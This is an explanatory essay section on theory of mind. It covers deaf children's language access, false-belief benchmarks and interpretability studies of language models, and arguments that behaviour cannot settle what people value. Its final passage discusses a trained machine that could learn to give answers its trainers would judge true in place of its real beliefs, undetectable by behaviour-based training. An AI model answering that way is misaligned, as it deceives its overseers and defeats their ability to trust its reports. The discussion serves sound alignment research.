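*Language and theory of mind* (Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister, 2007) reports a study of 176 deaf children aged 3 years 11 months to 8 years 3 months, some of whom used American Sign Language and some spoken English. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed in understanding false beliefs and what other people know. In an earlier review of 11 studies, *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism*, Peterson and Siegal found that deaf children from hearing families generally did no better on theory of mind tests than autistic people of similar mental age.

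Deaf children with deaf parents develop a theory of mind at the normal age, so deafness itself does not explain the delay. *Family Influences on the Cognitive Development of Profoundly Deaf Children* (2013) concludes that the delayed children lack relatives who sign well enough to hold a conversation with them.

Deaf people in Nicaragua created a new sign language after special schools brought them together from the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave its signers a false-belief task that used pictures and few words. The older signers had learned the language when it was new and used few signs for mental states. They did worse than the younger signers, although they were adults with more experience of other people. Two years later the older signers had learned more of these signs, and their scores had risen.

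*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes delays in deaf children even on tests that, like the Nicaraguan one, use very few words. This is evidence against the objection that children with little language may simply not understand the question.

Begby raises a more difficult objection in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*. People who fail false-belief tests often manage complicated everyday activities with others, and he asks why a laboratory test should outweigh such observations. His argument is a good reason to doubt that these people lack a theory of mind, but it is less persuasive as an explanation of the Nicaraguan results, because the same adults improved on the same kind of test as their language grew.

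Some evidence also conflicts with the idea that early access to language is enough. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes research in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on sarcasm, double bluffs and beliefs about beliefs. The few who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. However, the test was probably in writing, which would have favoured people who read well.

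### Sentences about what someone thought

If language does help children learn a theory of mind, it may do so through sentences with a *complement*, a clause that reports what someone thinks or says. "She thought that the shop was shut" can be true even if the shop was open, so a child who understands it has to keep what she thought separate from what was actually the case.

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* distinguishes three explanations of why children who understand complements also tend to pass false-belief tests:

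- Complements come late in a child's language, so understanding them may only be a sign of good language skills in general.
- Families who use such sentences talk a lot about what people think, and children may learn from what they say.
- The grammar may give children a way to hold two views of the world in mind and choose between them.

In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg tried to isolate the effect of the grammar. They took preschool children who had failed false-belief tests and trained some on complements, some on false beliefs, and some on relative clauses, as in "the girl who has the ball". Training on complements improved the children's scores on both theory of mind and grammar. Training on relative clauses, which are also complicated, did not improve their theory-of-mind scores. This counts against the explanation based on general language skill. It doesn't clearly distinguish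 between the other two explanations, because a child who practises reporting what people said also hears that people can say false things.

The order in which the abilities develop also suggests that language affects theory of mind. *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing* cites research that followed children over time and found that language influences later theory of mind rather than the reverse. It also reports that command of complements is linked to success on theory-of-mind tests that use few words, in both autistic children and children with a language disorder.

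Language therefore seems to help children develop a theory of mind as well as reveal it. The evidence is strongest for understanding beliefs, particularly false ones, and weak for understanding attention and goals, which infants seem to follow before they can talk. Children have usually watched people for several years by the time they learn what "thinks" means, and they probably use the word to organise what they have already seen.

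A text-only learner gets all the grammar, and novels contain a lot of talk about what people think. But none of these experiments separated language from both perception and conversation. Even the Nicaraguan adults could see the people they were learning to describe. So only machines can help answer whether language alone could teach a theory of mind.

### Small language models

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested GPT-3.5 on false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives its score as 93 per cent, about the level of a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman soon showed that the model answered wrongly after small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent. Both results come from models that are now obsolete, but the dispute made researchers more careful about using stories that a model might have seen in training.

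Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran a larger test on models that anyone can download. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge. The story breaks off after David comes home and "thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. In a matching version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so "fridge" is correct. They also varied the order in which the story mentioned the two places, and whether the last sentence stated what David thinks or where he looks. Twelve stories in 16 versions each gave 192 passages.

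Of the 41 models, 14 responded reliably to whether the character knew about the move. The best model was right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average was 56.4 per cent, while guessing would give 50. In comparison, 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7 per cent of the time.

The base models are the most informative because they come closest to a text-only learner. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the best performers, and fine-tuning models to follow instructions made no reliable difference across the sample. A strong version of Bisk and colleagues' prediction, that training on text would do little to make models guess at mental states, now looks wrong. But false-belief stories are common in training text, so a model could have done well by learning how such stories usually go.

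Trott and colleagues also found that both models and people chose the old location more often when the sentence stated what David *thinks* than when it stated where he *looks*. This effect was about as large in people as in the average model. Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, so a learner could pick up this bias from text. But the effect of what David had seen was much larger in people than in any of the models, though the models had read far more than a person could in a lifetime. People therefore probably rely on something besides language statistics, perhaps perception, social contact or an inborn ability.

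All 41 models are small by current standards, and none came out in 2026. Among them, scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not continue the trend, and the best of them scored 73.4 per cent.

### Stronger models and harder tests

Stronger models have little trouble with simple false-belief stories. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100 per cent to the container where a character wrongly expected to find an object, and none to the container where the object really was. The experimenters tested for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge affect one's guess about what others believe, and found no sign of it in GPT-5.

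The classic story has become too familiar to be a good test. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025), GPT-4 and the Chinese model R1 both scored 100 per cent on it, but only 75 and 87 per cent on randomly generated stories of the same length. Getachew and Saparov also wrote stories with 100 events and asked questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" They then asked for the same information without mentioning thoughts, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. Models generally did better on the questions that didn't mention thoughts. On the questions that did, GPT-5.4 scored only 9 points higher than the much older GPT-4.

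Questions about what one person thinks another thinks can be easier than they look. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four saw the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake is. In an earlier benchmark of such questions, only 3 of the 120 questions with four people required the reader to distinguish four views.

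You and colleagues therefore wrote stories in which each added person depends on a different event. They asked models 1,000 questions about these stories, and the models had to answer directly, without extended reasoning. Twenty people also answered questions about three of the stories.

| People whose thoughts the question nests | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
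| 1 | 92.0% | 69.5% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 33.0% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 42.5% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.5% | 11.7% |

The table shows that few people or models can follow four or five nested thoughts without effort. It doesn't show that models are better at this than people, since the human scores are low partly because participants couldn't reread the stories. With extended reasoning, four leading models averaged about 60 per cent on the questions with four people and 58 per cent on those with five. Offering seven answers to choose from raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on the prose versions of the stories from 34 to 92 per cent but hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's.

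A model that can identify what someone believes may still fail to use that belief to predict what the person will do. Suppose a story describes a shopper taking a sealed tube of crisps to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. *SimpleToM* (2024) asks pairs of questions such as whether the shopper knows about the mould, and whether she will pay for the crisps or complain about them. Even large models, including GPT-5 in a later version of the paper, scored at least 30 per cent lower on what people would do than on what they knew.

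Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether three small models could identify what a character knew and predict what the character would do. Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.4 per cent of the time about what the character knew, but only 28.9 per cent of the time about what the character would do, much worse than guessing between the two possible answers. It seems to have predicted behaviour from what was true in the story instead of from what the character knew. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's mental state, its accuracy rose to 63.2 per cent. So it had the information it needed for many of these predictions but didn't use it without the reminder.

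Tests measure this use of beliefs more directly when the model has to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making Anne believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. The models could not talk to the characters. They had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that each character saw only what fitted the goal. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. Its results varied more than theirs between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital, which suggests that its method was less general.

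Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play games against computer opponents that adapted to their moves. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent, and did better than people. In another game, older models scored higher when prompted to predict the opponent's move first. But Gemini 2.0 Flash improved even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher score is not always evidence that a player understands its opponent.

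### How models keep track of beliefs

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. From this activity, simple classifiers could identify both what a story's character believed and what was true. When the experimenters pushed the activity in the directions the classifiers had found, the models' answers changed, so the models were using this information.

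*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) works out the steps in more detail, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The researchers asked the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

As the model processes the story, it marks each character, object and drink as first or second, and stores the marks for Carla and the cup with the word "coffee". To answer the question, it uses the marks for the second character and second object to retrieve the mark "second drink". It then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a *lookback*. If the story mentions that Carla can see Bob, another lookback adds what Bob did to the model's record of what Carla knows.

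To check this account, the researchers used a second story in which the right answer, "tea", was the first drink. They copied the model's internal activity at the end of the second story's question into its run on the original story. With activity from a late layer, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word by that layer. With activity from a middle layer, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied activity evidently represented "the first drink", which in the original story was beer. A model that only matched the question to a memorised answer would not be expected to answer "beer".

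Lookbacks could serve many purposes besides tracking beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested whether models have machinery that is specific to minds. They compared three situations in which a representation may or may not match the world:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner moves it after she has left.
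- Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner moves it afterwards.
- A computer program copies a list and then changes the original, so that the copy keeps the old values.

Each case has a matching version in which the representation reflects the change. Alice watches the truck move, the photographer comes later, or the program gives the same list a second name instead of copying it.

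Sahin and colleagues worked mostly with Qwen2.5-14B. They swapped the outputs of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, between matching versions of a prompt. One group of heads responded to whether the representation differed from the world, and another group in later layers retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads detected the difference for beliefs, code and photographs. The pattern of their effects for beliefs correlated at about 0.9 with the pattern for code and about 0.76 with that for photographs.

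The researchers then recorded how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between up-to-date and outdated photographs, and added this difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. The photograph difference pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more than the equivalent difference from belief stories did. The difference from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer in the other directions was weaker, so the model uses a shared mechanism for the three tasks but does not process them identically.

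Human brains seem to work differently. Many experiments have found that one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs, though some researchers dispute the interpretation. Sahin and colleagues don't claim that models lack an equivalent. They used only three story templates and two models, and might have missed circuits specific to beliefs.

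### Whether a general mechanism is a theory of mind

A theory of mind is an ability, and having it doesn't require special machinery, so these models could have one even if they only have a way to tell when a record is out of date. People may not all use the same method either. *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* reports that between 20 and 50 per cent of autistic children pass false-belief tests. It quotes Francesca Happé's suggestion that some may solve them "in an unusually conscious and logical way" by using language. It would be strange to deny that such a child can correctly attribute a belief to Maxi just because other children do so without thinking.

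A better reason for doubt is that beliefs guide action together with desires. Maxi goes to the blue cupboard because he thinks the chocolate is there and he wants it, so a reader needs both facts to predict what he does. A photograph of the cupboard could show the same outdated location, but it has no desires to act on. Sahin and colleagues didn't test desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs, so the mechanism they found is at most one part of a theory of mind. The results on SimpleToM suggest that models have more trouble predicting an action from a belief than identifying the belief.

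A general mechanism would make it easier for a text-only learner to start learning a theory of mind. Predicting the next word requires no interpretation at the start, and a learner could discover from code that a copy can differ from its original, then notice the same about old maps and photographs. "Maxi thinks" would then be another case of something it already understood, without its having to know about minds first. This is only a possibility, because Sahin and colleagues didn't investigate how the mechanism developed or whether it came from pretraining.

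### From tests to ordinary reading

False-belief stories state who was in the room and who was not, and someone then asks the reader what a character believes. Ordinary reading seldom includes either the information or the question. The newspaper sentence about the leaked memo doesn't mention whether the minister had read it, and nobody asks what the minister believes about the bridge, so the reader has to notice without prompting that her beliefs matter.

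Llama's improvement after a reminder shows that a model can correctly answer a direct question about a belief and still overlook that belief when nobody asks about it. Trott and colleagues' experiment comes closer to ordinary reading, because their models only had to continue a sentence. Two-thirds of the models showed no reliable sensitivity to what the character knew, but nobody has published the same measurement for the strongest commercial models. Those models do well when they can reason at length before answering, which is more like solving a puzzle than ordinary reading.

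These tests also leave out the person who wrote the text. To answer the question about Maxi, a child has to take the storyteller's word that the chocolate is now in the green cupboard. The storyteller is never mistaken, joking or lying, so a child can get every answer right by attributing beliefs only to the characters and trusting the storyteller completely. A reader who did the same with the notes on the tree might work out what Tom believes about the bridge and still miss the joke about the Pope.

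## Why behaviour and text do not settle what people value or mean sincerely

To see that the Pope note is a joke, a reader has to work out what its writer wants as well as what the writer believes. The usual evidence about what people want is their behaviour, including what they say and write. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this evidence is not enough, even for an observer who has all of it.

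### One pattern of behaviour, several explanations

Nora goes to bed at eleven. If her phone is beside the bed, she watches videos until one, but if she has left it in the kitchen, she goes to sleep. Most people would say she wants to sleep but the phone tempts her.

Mindermann and Armstrong call the full list of what someone does in each situation a *policy*. They explain a policy with a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, which contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases, turns the reward function into a policy. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π.

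At least four pairs fit Nora:

| Explanation | Planner | Phone by the bed: reward for watching / sleeping | Phone in the kitchen: reward for fetching it / sleeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Picks what she wants most, but gives in to a phone within reach | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Rational | Always picks what she wants most | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Anti-rational | Always picks what she wants least | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
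| Indifferent | Does the same things whatever she wants | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The anti-rational explanation fits Nora's behaviour because two reversals cancel out. The planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R), and therefore −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The mirror solution for the three diaries had the same form, but someone could have ruled it out by looking at the bridge. Watching Nora can't rule out any of the four explanations, because all four predict the same actions in every situation. An indifferent planner fits any reward function, so her behaviour alone is compatible with her wanting anything.

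Nora's remark the next morning, "I wish I'd gone to sleep", doesn't settle what she values, because making it is another action in her policy. On the rational explanation, she says it because she wants to, perhaps to get sympathy. The same is true of everything she has ever written.

The result matters for inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine works out what people want by observing them. Suppose an assistant hides Nora's phone to help her sleep. If the rational explanation is right, the assistant has spoiled her evening. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such an assistant does, some reward function that Nora's behaviour can't rule out makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

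Knowing how someone works inside may not settle what they value either. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an observer presses a switch, after which the agent presses a different button. We could describe the switch as coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, as a release from annoying social obligations, or as a change in what the agent enjoys. Each description implies something different about what the agent wants, even though we know its entire program.

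### Why the simplest explanation need not be the sensible one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
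2. A programmer can build the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code. For the rational pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. The sensible pair needs a longer program, because it must also specify which of Nora's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.

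If simplicity determines the starting probabilities, each extra bit in a pair's program halves that pair's probability. A sensible pair that needs 100 more bits than the indifferent pair starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. Both predict the same behaviour, so no observation can change the ratio.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the first two steps for any reasonable programming language but only argue for the third. They note that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to state the size of this bias for each product and person. People also disagree about what is irrational, and change their minds about their own values when someone asks questions in a different order.

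A good objection to step 3 is that Nora's behaviour comes from her brain, and the shortest program that produces it may need to represent her wants and her weakness for videos. The sensible pair would then be complicated but still among the simplest that fit. Physicists could likewise put the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions and leave the laws of nature empty, but few of them give up on simplicity for that reason. One reply is that physicists are trying to predict events, whereas all of Nora's pairs already predict the same events.

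Even if the objection succeeds, simplicity doesn't distinguish the sensible pair from its exact opposite, because they differ by only two minus signs. A programmer can write Nora as someone who picks the option with the highest score or the lowest. Nothing in the program shows whether a high score stands for something she wants or dreads.

An ordinary person's behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way as a perfectly anti-rational person's. A longer version of the paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), describes Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, and she calls Bob's bet even though he has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to enjoy a big win, and believe from his confidence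 that he has the better hand.

Looking at Alice's thought process might settle it if it contained a step labelled "estimate from the cards" or "estimate from Bob's behaviour". But brains have no such labels, so an observer would have to work out what each part of hers represents. We could also watch Alice in other games, but we would then be interpreting her as people usually interpret each other, using assumptions that don't come from her behaviour.

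### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions*. A normative assumption favours some pairs over others that produce the same policy, so nobody can derive it by observing that policy. It may concern what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's constraints on interpreting Karl, such as charity, play the same role.

One possible assumption is that people are usually honest when they express regret. "I wish I'd gone to sleep" is then evidence that Nora wanted to sleep. But she might also want to hide this, and be so bad at getting what she wants that she blurts out the truth, so further assumptions are needed to exclude that possibility. The assumption about regret also needs exceptions, for instance for people who apologise only to be polite.

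*Normative assumptions* shows how much such judgements depend on context. Imagine three experiments in which shoppers offer more or less for the same product:

- They have just heard a high or a low random number.
- The seller has complimented or insulted them.
- The seller has complimented or insulted them, and they know that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

The first difference in price looks like a bias, the last looks like a reasonable response, and the second is somewhere in between. In each case something other than the product changes what people pay. We call the first a bias because we think random numbers have nothing to do with what people care about, while insults and reputation do.

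Researchers who infer preferences from choices also have to make assumptions, for the same reason that Karla's choices did not settle what she believed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a researcher assumes that a serving player wants only to win the game, which makes the player's choices much better evidence of what the player expects. Other researchers assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities, and then infer what they want.

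How much a researcher can learn about what someone values also depends on what the researcher assumes about how that person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what works. If the researcher assumes only that this person's mistakes become negligible on average, the researcher can infer the person's favourite action in each situation but not how the other actions compare. The researcher can estimate the values of all the actions by assuming instead that people choose better options more often, according to a fixed formula. But real people don't follow this formula, since they would have to know exactly how good each option is.

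### The alien who trusts outbursts

Armstrong imagines an intelligent alien trying to learn how human minds work. The alien notices that people talk differently in public than in private, and differently when calm than when emotional. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she concludes that humans are too.

She finds plenty of evidence for this. Some people calmly write that strong emotions are authentic, and she takes this as an accidental admission of the truth. People also praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then obey them. Their obedience fits the praise, so she decides the mockery is only a way of making friends.

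Suppose someone takes her aside and calmly explains that she has it backwards. She ignores this because it is calm and private. She may even agree politely, since she thinks calm agreement means nothing, so it could take her teachers a long time to discover what she really believes. If they then shout the correction in a public square, other people will shout the opposite. The teachers will also sound unnatural, because they planned their outburst calmly beforehand. So she adds to her theory that public outbursts are insincere if people planned them in private, which is true but makes her mistake harder to correct.

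An alien who could only read would have even less chance of finding out what people value. Most careful writing on the subject is calm, so she would discount philosophy books and private diaries and trust slogans and angry speeches.

Her theory has some merit, because some people say what they really think only when they lose their temper. Armstrong accepts that the truth is more complicated than "calm and private is sincere". But the alien has no good way to find out which outbursts to believe.

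We can make a strong or a weak claim about her. The strong claim is that even with unlimited time and perfect reasoning, she could not learn a human theory of mind from observation. The theorem supports this if she starts without normative assumptions and if having a theory of mind includes knowing what people want. The weak claim is that a clever alien with plenty of data would not succeed in a reasonable time. If she starts with some normative assumptions, the theorem no longer shows she must fail, but the weak claim could still be true. The story describes one way it could be true but doesn't show how likely that is.

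### Could she discover her mistake?

The alien could test her theory on facts that people have a motive to lie about. Suppose a mayor angrily denies in a speech that he owes money, but admits it to his sister. If bank records show the debt, he told his sister the truth. A few hundred such cases would show whether people are generally more accurate in public or in private.

This test would probably correct her about debts. But to choose the cases, she has to know when people have a motive to lie, which requires knowing what they want. Human psychologists can choose them because they start with roughly the same theory of mind as the people they study. She could also accept the result about debts and still think that people are honest about their values only when they shout, because there are no records of values to check their words against, as there are bank records for debts.

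She also seems overconfident, since a good reasoner who knew that several explanations fit the evidence equally well would stay uncertain. But her predictions might be excellent, so they wouldn't reveal that other explanations fit too. Uncertainty also wouldn't help her much in deciding what to do for anyone. If she thinks Nora is equally likely to have some reward function or its exact opposite, every possible favour has an expected value of zero.

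People, however, interpret each other successfully every day. One person guesses what another wants, the other confirms it, and the guess predicts what happens next. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Evolution could have supplied these by giving people similar ways of understanding and predicting others. The shared assumptions would then explain why people agree with each other, so their agreement wouldn't show that behaviour alone settles what anyone wants.

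If the reply is right, a learner that starts with the same assumptions as people could still interpret them about as well as they interpret each other. But these assumptions differ somewhat between cultures. In a 1984 comparison that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The assumptions may also work badly for minds very unlike human ones, or in situations very unlike those in which people evolved.

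### How far a few examples would go

The alien's teachers could give her labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "here she means what she says". An apprentice baker learns what the master calls "tired" dough from a few dozen loaves, without a definition. Perhaps a learner could pick up what people call "wanting something" in the same way.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of this idea. At first, a learner could treat everything people have written as *speech acts*, things people say for effect, like a dishonest politician's speech. In the optimistic version, a few labels are enough to give the learner a rough concept of a preference. It can then start to use psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as information about people, and to recognise lies and exaggerations.

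In the pessimistic version, preferences and biases are too mixed up for a few labels to separate. For example, the brain seems to use part of its machinery for disgust in moral judgements about purity. A learner might therefore sort the labelled examples correctly but get everything else wrong. More text would not help, because the learner would treat a psychology paper only as something a psychologist was likely to write.

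Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with Herodotus's remark that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Sensible readers consider who Herodotus was, what he had lived through, and whether he wrote it at all, rather than treating the remark as an exact measurement of what people prefer. They do this using their own theory of mind, which is what the learner is trying to get from the text. Armstrong calls this a "chicken and egg problem", and it is the same circularity that a text-only learner faces, applied to values.

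Collecting more labels doesn't completely avoid the problem. *Normative assumptions* points out that a database of lies consists of what some people said about whether others were lying, so anyone who uses it is trusting the labellers. That seems acceptable when the labels are about simple cases, but less so when they are about what people value most.

Some evidence favours the pessimistic version. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models a record of a user's choices between AI tools. In one set, the user always chose tools that avoided harm and used formal language over tools that promoted justice and used informal language. The models then had to predict whether the user would prefer an informal tool that avoided harm or a formal one that promoted justice. On average, they chose the option that matched the user's moral value 30 per cent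 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did slightly better when told to go by the value, but still worse than chance.

The user's earlier choices fitted both predictions equally well, so the models didn't misread the data. They chose a prediction by making an assumption, usually that the user cared about style. Most people would probably think that avoiding harm matters more, but that is also an assumption. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may assume something different.

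Behaviour can reveal more when researchers know what to look for. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports an experiment with AI agents that had 36 different profiles. Programs analysing the agents' actions identified what the agents were pursuing 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but identified their belief systems, which affect how they interpret their goals, at most 34 per cent of the time. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the researchers had a list of possible profiles and knew each agent's profile, whereas the theorem is about a learner with no such list.

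### Inferring some values from others

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a reason for optimism. Most people have never had a chance to show how they feel about a scorpion in the bedroom. But de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, doesn't want one there tonight, because a scorpion would threaten health and other things that the cousin surely values. People want many things only because they lead to other things, so an observer who knows some of someone's values can work out many more.

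In the paper's example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want flu. The vaccination is worth as much to her as the difference she thinks it makes:

V(vaccinated) = [V(flu) × P(flu | vaccinated) + V(no flu) × P(no flu | vaccinated)] − [V(flu) × P(flu | not vaccinated) + V(no flu) × P(no flu | not vaccinated)]

Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 5 per cent with the vaccine and 20 per cent without. The vaccination is then worth −0.5 − (−2), or 1.5. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can also reason backwards and conclude that she doesn't want flu.

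This is a good answer to the worry that human values are too numerous and messy to learn from examples. It would also help in unprecedented situations, because someone who knows that people want to stay alive can infer that they would want to avoid a new kind of catastrophe.

But the calculation doesn't show where the first values come from. If we reverse every value, so that Miriam *wants* flu, the vaccination is worth −1.5 to her. An anti-rational Miriam would still get vaccinated, because she always picks what she wants least. Her values are so closely connected that a single mistake about the sign reverses all of them. Assuming that people usually try to get what they want prevents this mistake. De Font-Reaulx makes this assumption openly, and treats the fact that many explanations fit the same behaviour as a separate problem. The argument gives some reason to hope that a learner needs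 only a few normative assumptions, but not that it can do without them.

### Predicting what people say and knowing what they value

A learner can predict people very well without knowing what they value. More data can teach it that Nora will watch videos, regret it in the morning and tell a friend that her phone is ruining her life. It can also learn how the friend will interpret this, because people write down what they think of each other. The theorem doesn't limit how good these predictions can get, since all the pairs that fit Nora make the same ones.

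Predicting Nora's words and actions is a different task from deciding which of them express what she values. A learner might predict perfectly what she would say at one in the morning, at breakfast, and after a long talk with a doctor. If those answers differ, the learner still needs a rule for choosing among them. One such rule is to go by what she says after calm reflection, but the alien would reject it.

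Developers choose rules of this kind when they train language models on which answers people prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that such training assumes, among other things, that preferences adequately represent human values. It also reports a common criticism that current methods treat everybody's preferences as alike and unchanging. If Nora prefers whichever app keeps her awake, a model trained on her choices will learn to keep her awake.

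Some people would say that Nora's values are an interpretation that people adopt to get along with her, and that a learner that can predict this interpretation knows all there is to know about them. De Font-Reaulx instead treats values as psychological facts. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement. On either view, a learner has to do more than predict Nora to help her, because it has to choose which interpretation to act on.

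A text-only learner may therefore get closer to a human theory of mind than the theorem first suggests. It could learn from novels and letters how people usually interpret each other, then assume that these interpretations are mostly right. This normative assumption can be stated briefly, but the learner can't confirm it by reading more, and it gives no clear guidance where people disagree.

### Whether the theorem applies to factual claims

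The theorem is about what people want, and it can't show that people's factual claims are unreliable. It assumes that the observer already knows everything about the environment, including whether the bridge is closed. An observer who can see the bridge can check how often notes about it are true without deciding why anyone wrote them.

Sincerity is harder to establish. Someone who writes "The bridge is closed" may believe it and want to inform walkers, or may believe the bridge is open and want to mislead them. If the bridge is closed, the note is true either way, even though the second writer meant to deceive. A reader can therefore learn from experience that notes are accurate without learning that their writers are honest. To tell the two writers apart, the reader has to attribute beliefs and desires to them, which requires the kind of assumptions that the theorem requires.

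A text-only learner also has trouble with accuracy, because it can't look at the bridge. But evidence about the bridge exists, even if the learner can't get it, whereas no observation of Nora's behaviour could distinguish between the pairs that fit her.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about machines that answer factual questions. Suppose trainers teach a machine to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They can check its answers about these measurements, but they can't check its answers about whether the sun was shining, because nobody measured that. They hope the machine will learn to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer they would judge to be true.

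As long as the trainers' judgements are correct, these two ways of answering earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that considers only the machine's behaviour guarantees the honest machine, even if the feedback in training is perfect. This doesn't mean that the dishonest machine is likely. Unlike Nora's planners, the two machines would eventually behave differently, when they know something that their trainers would get wrong.
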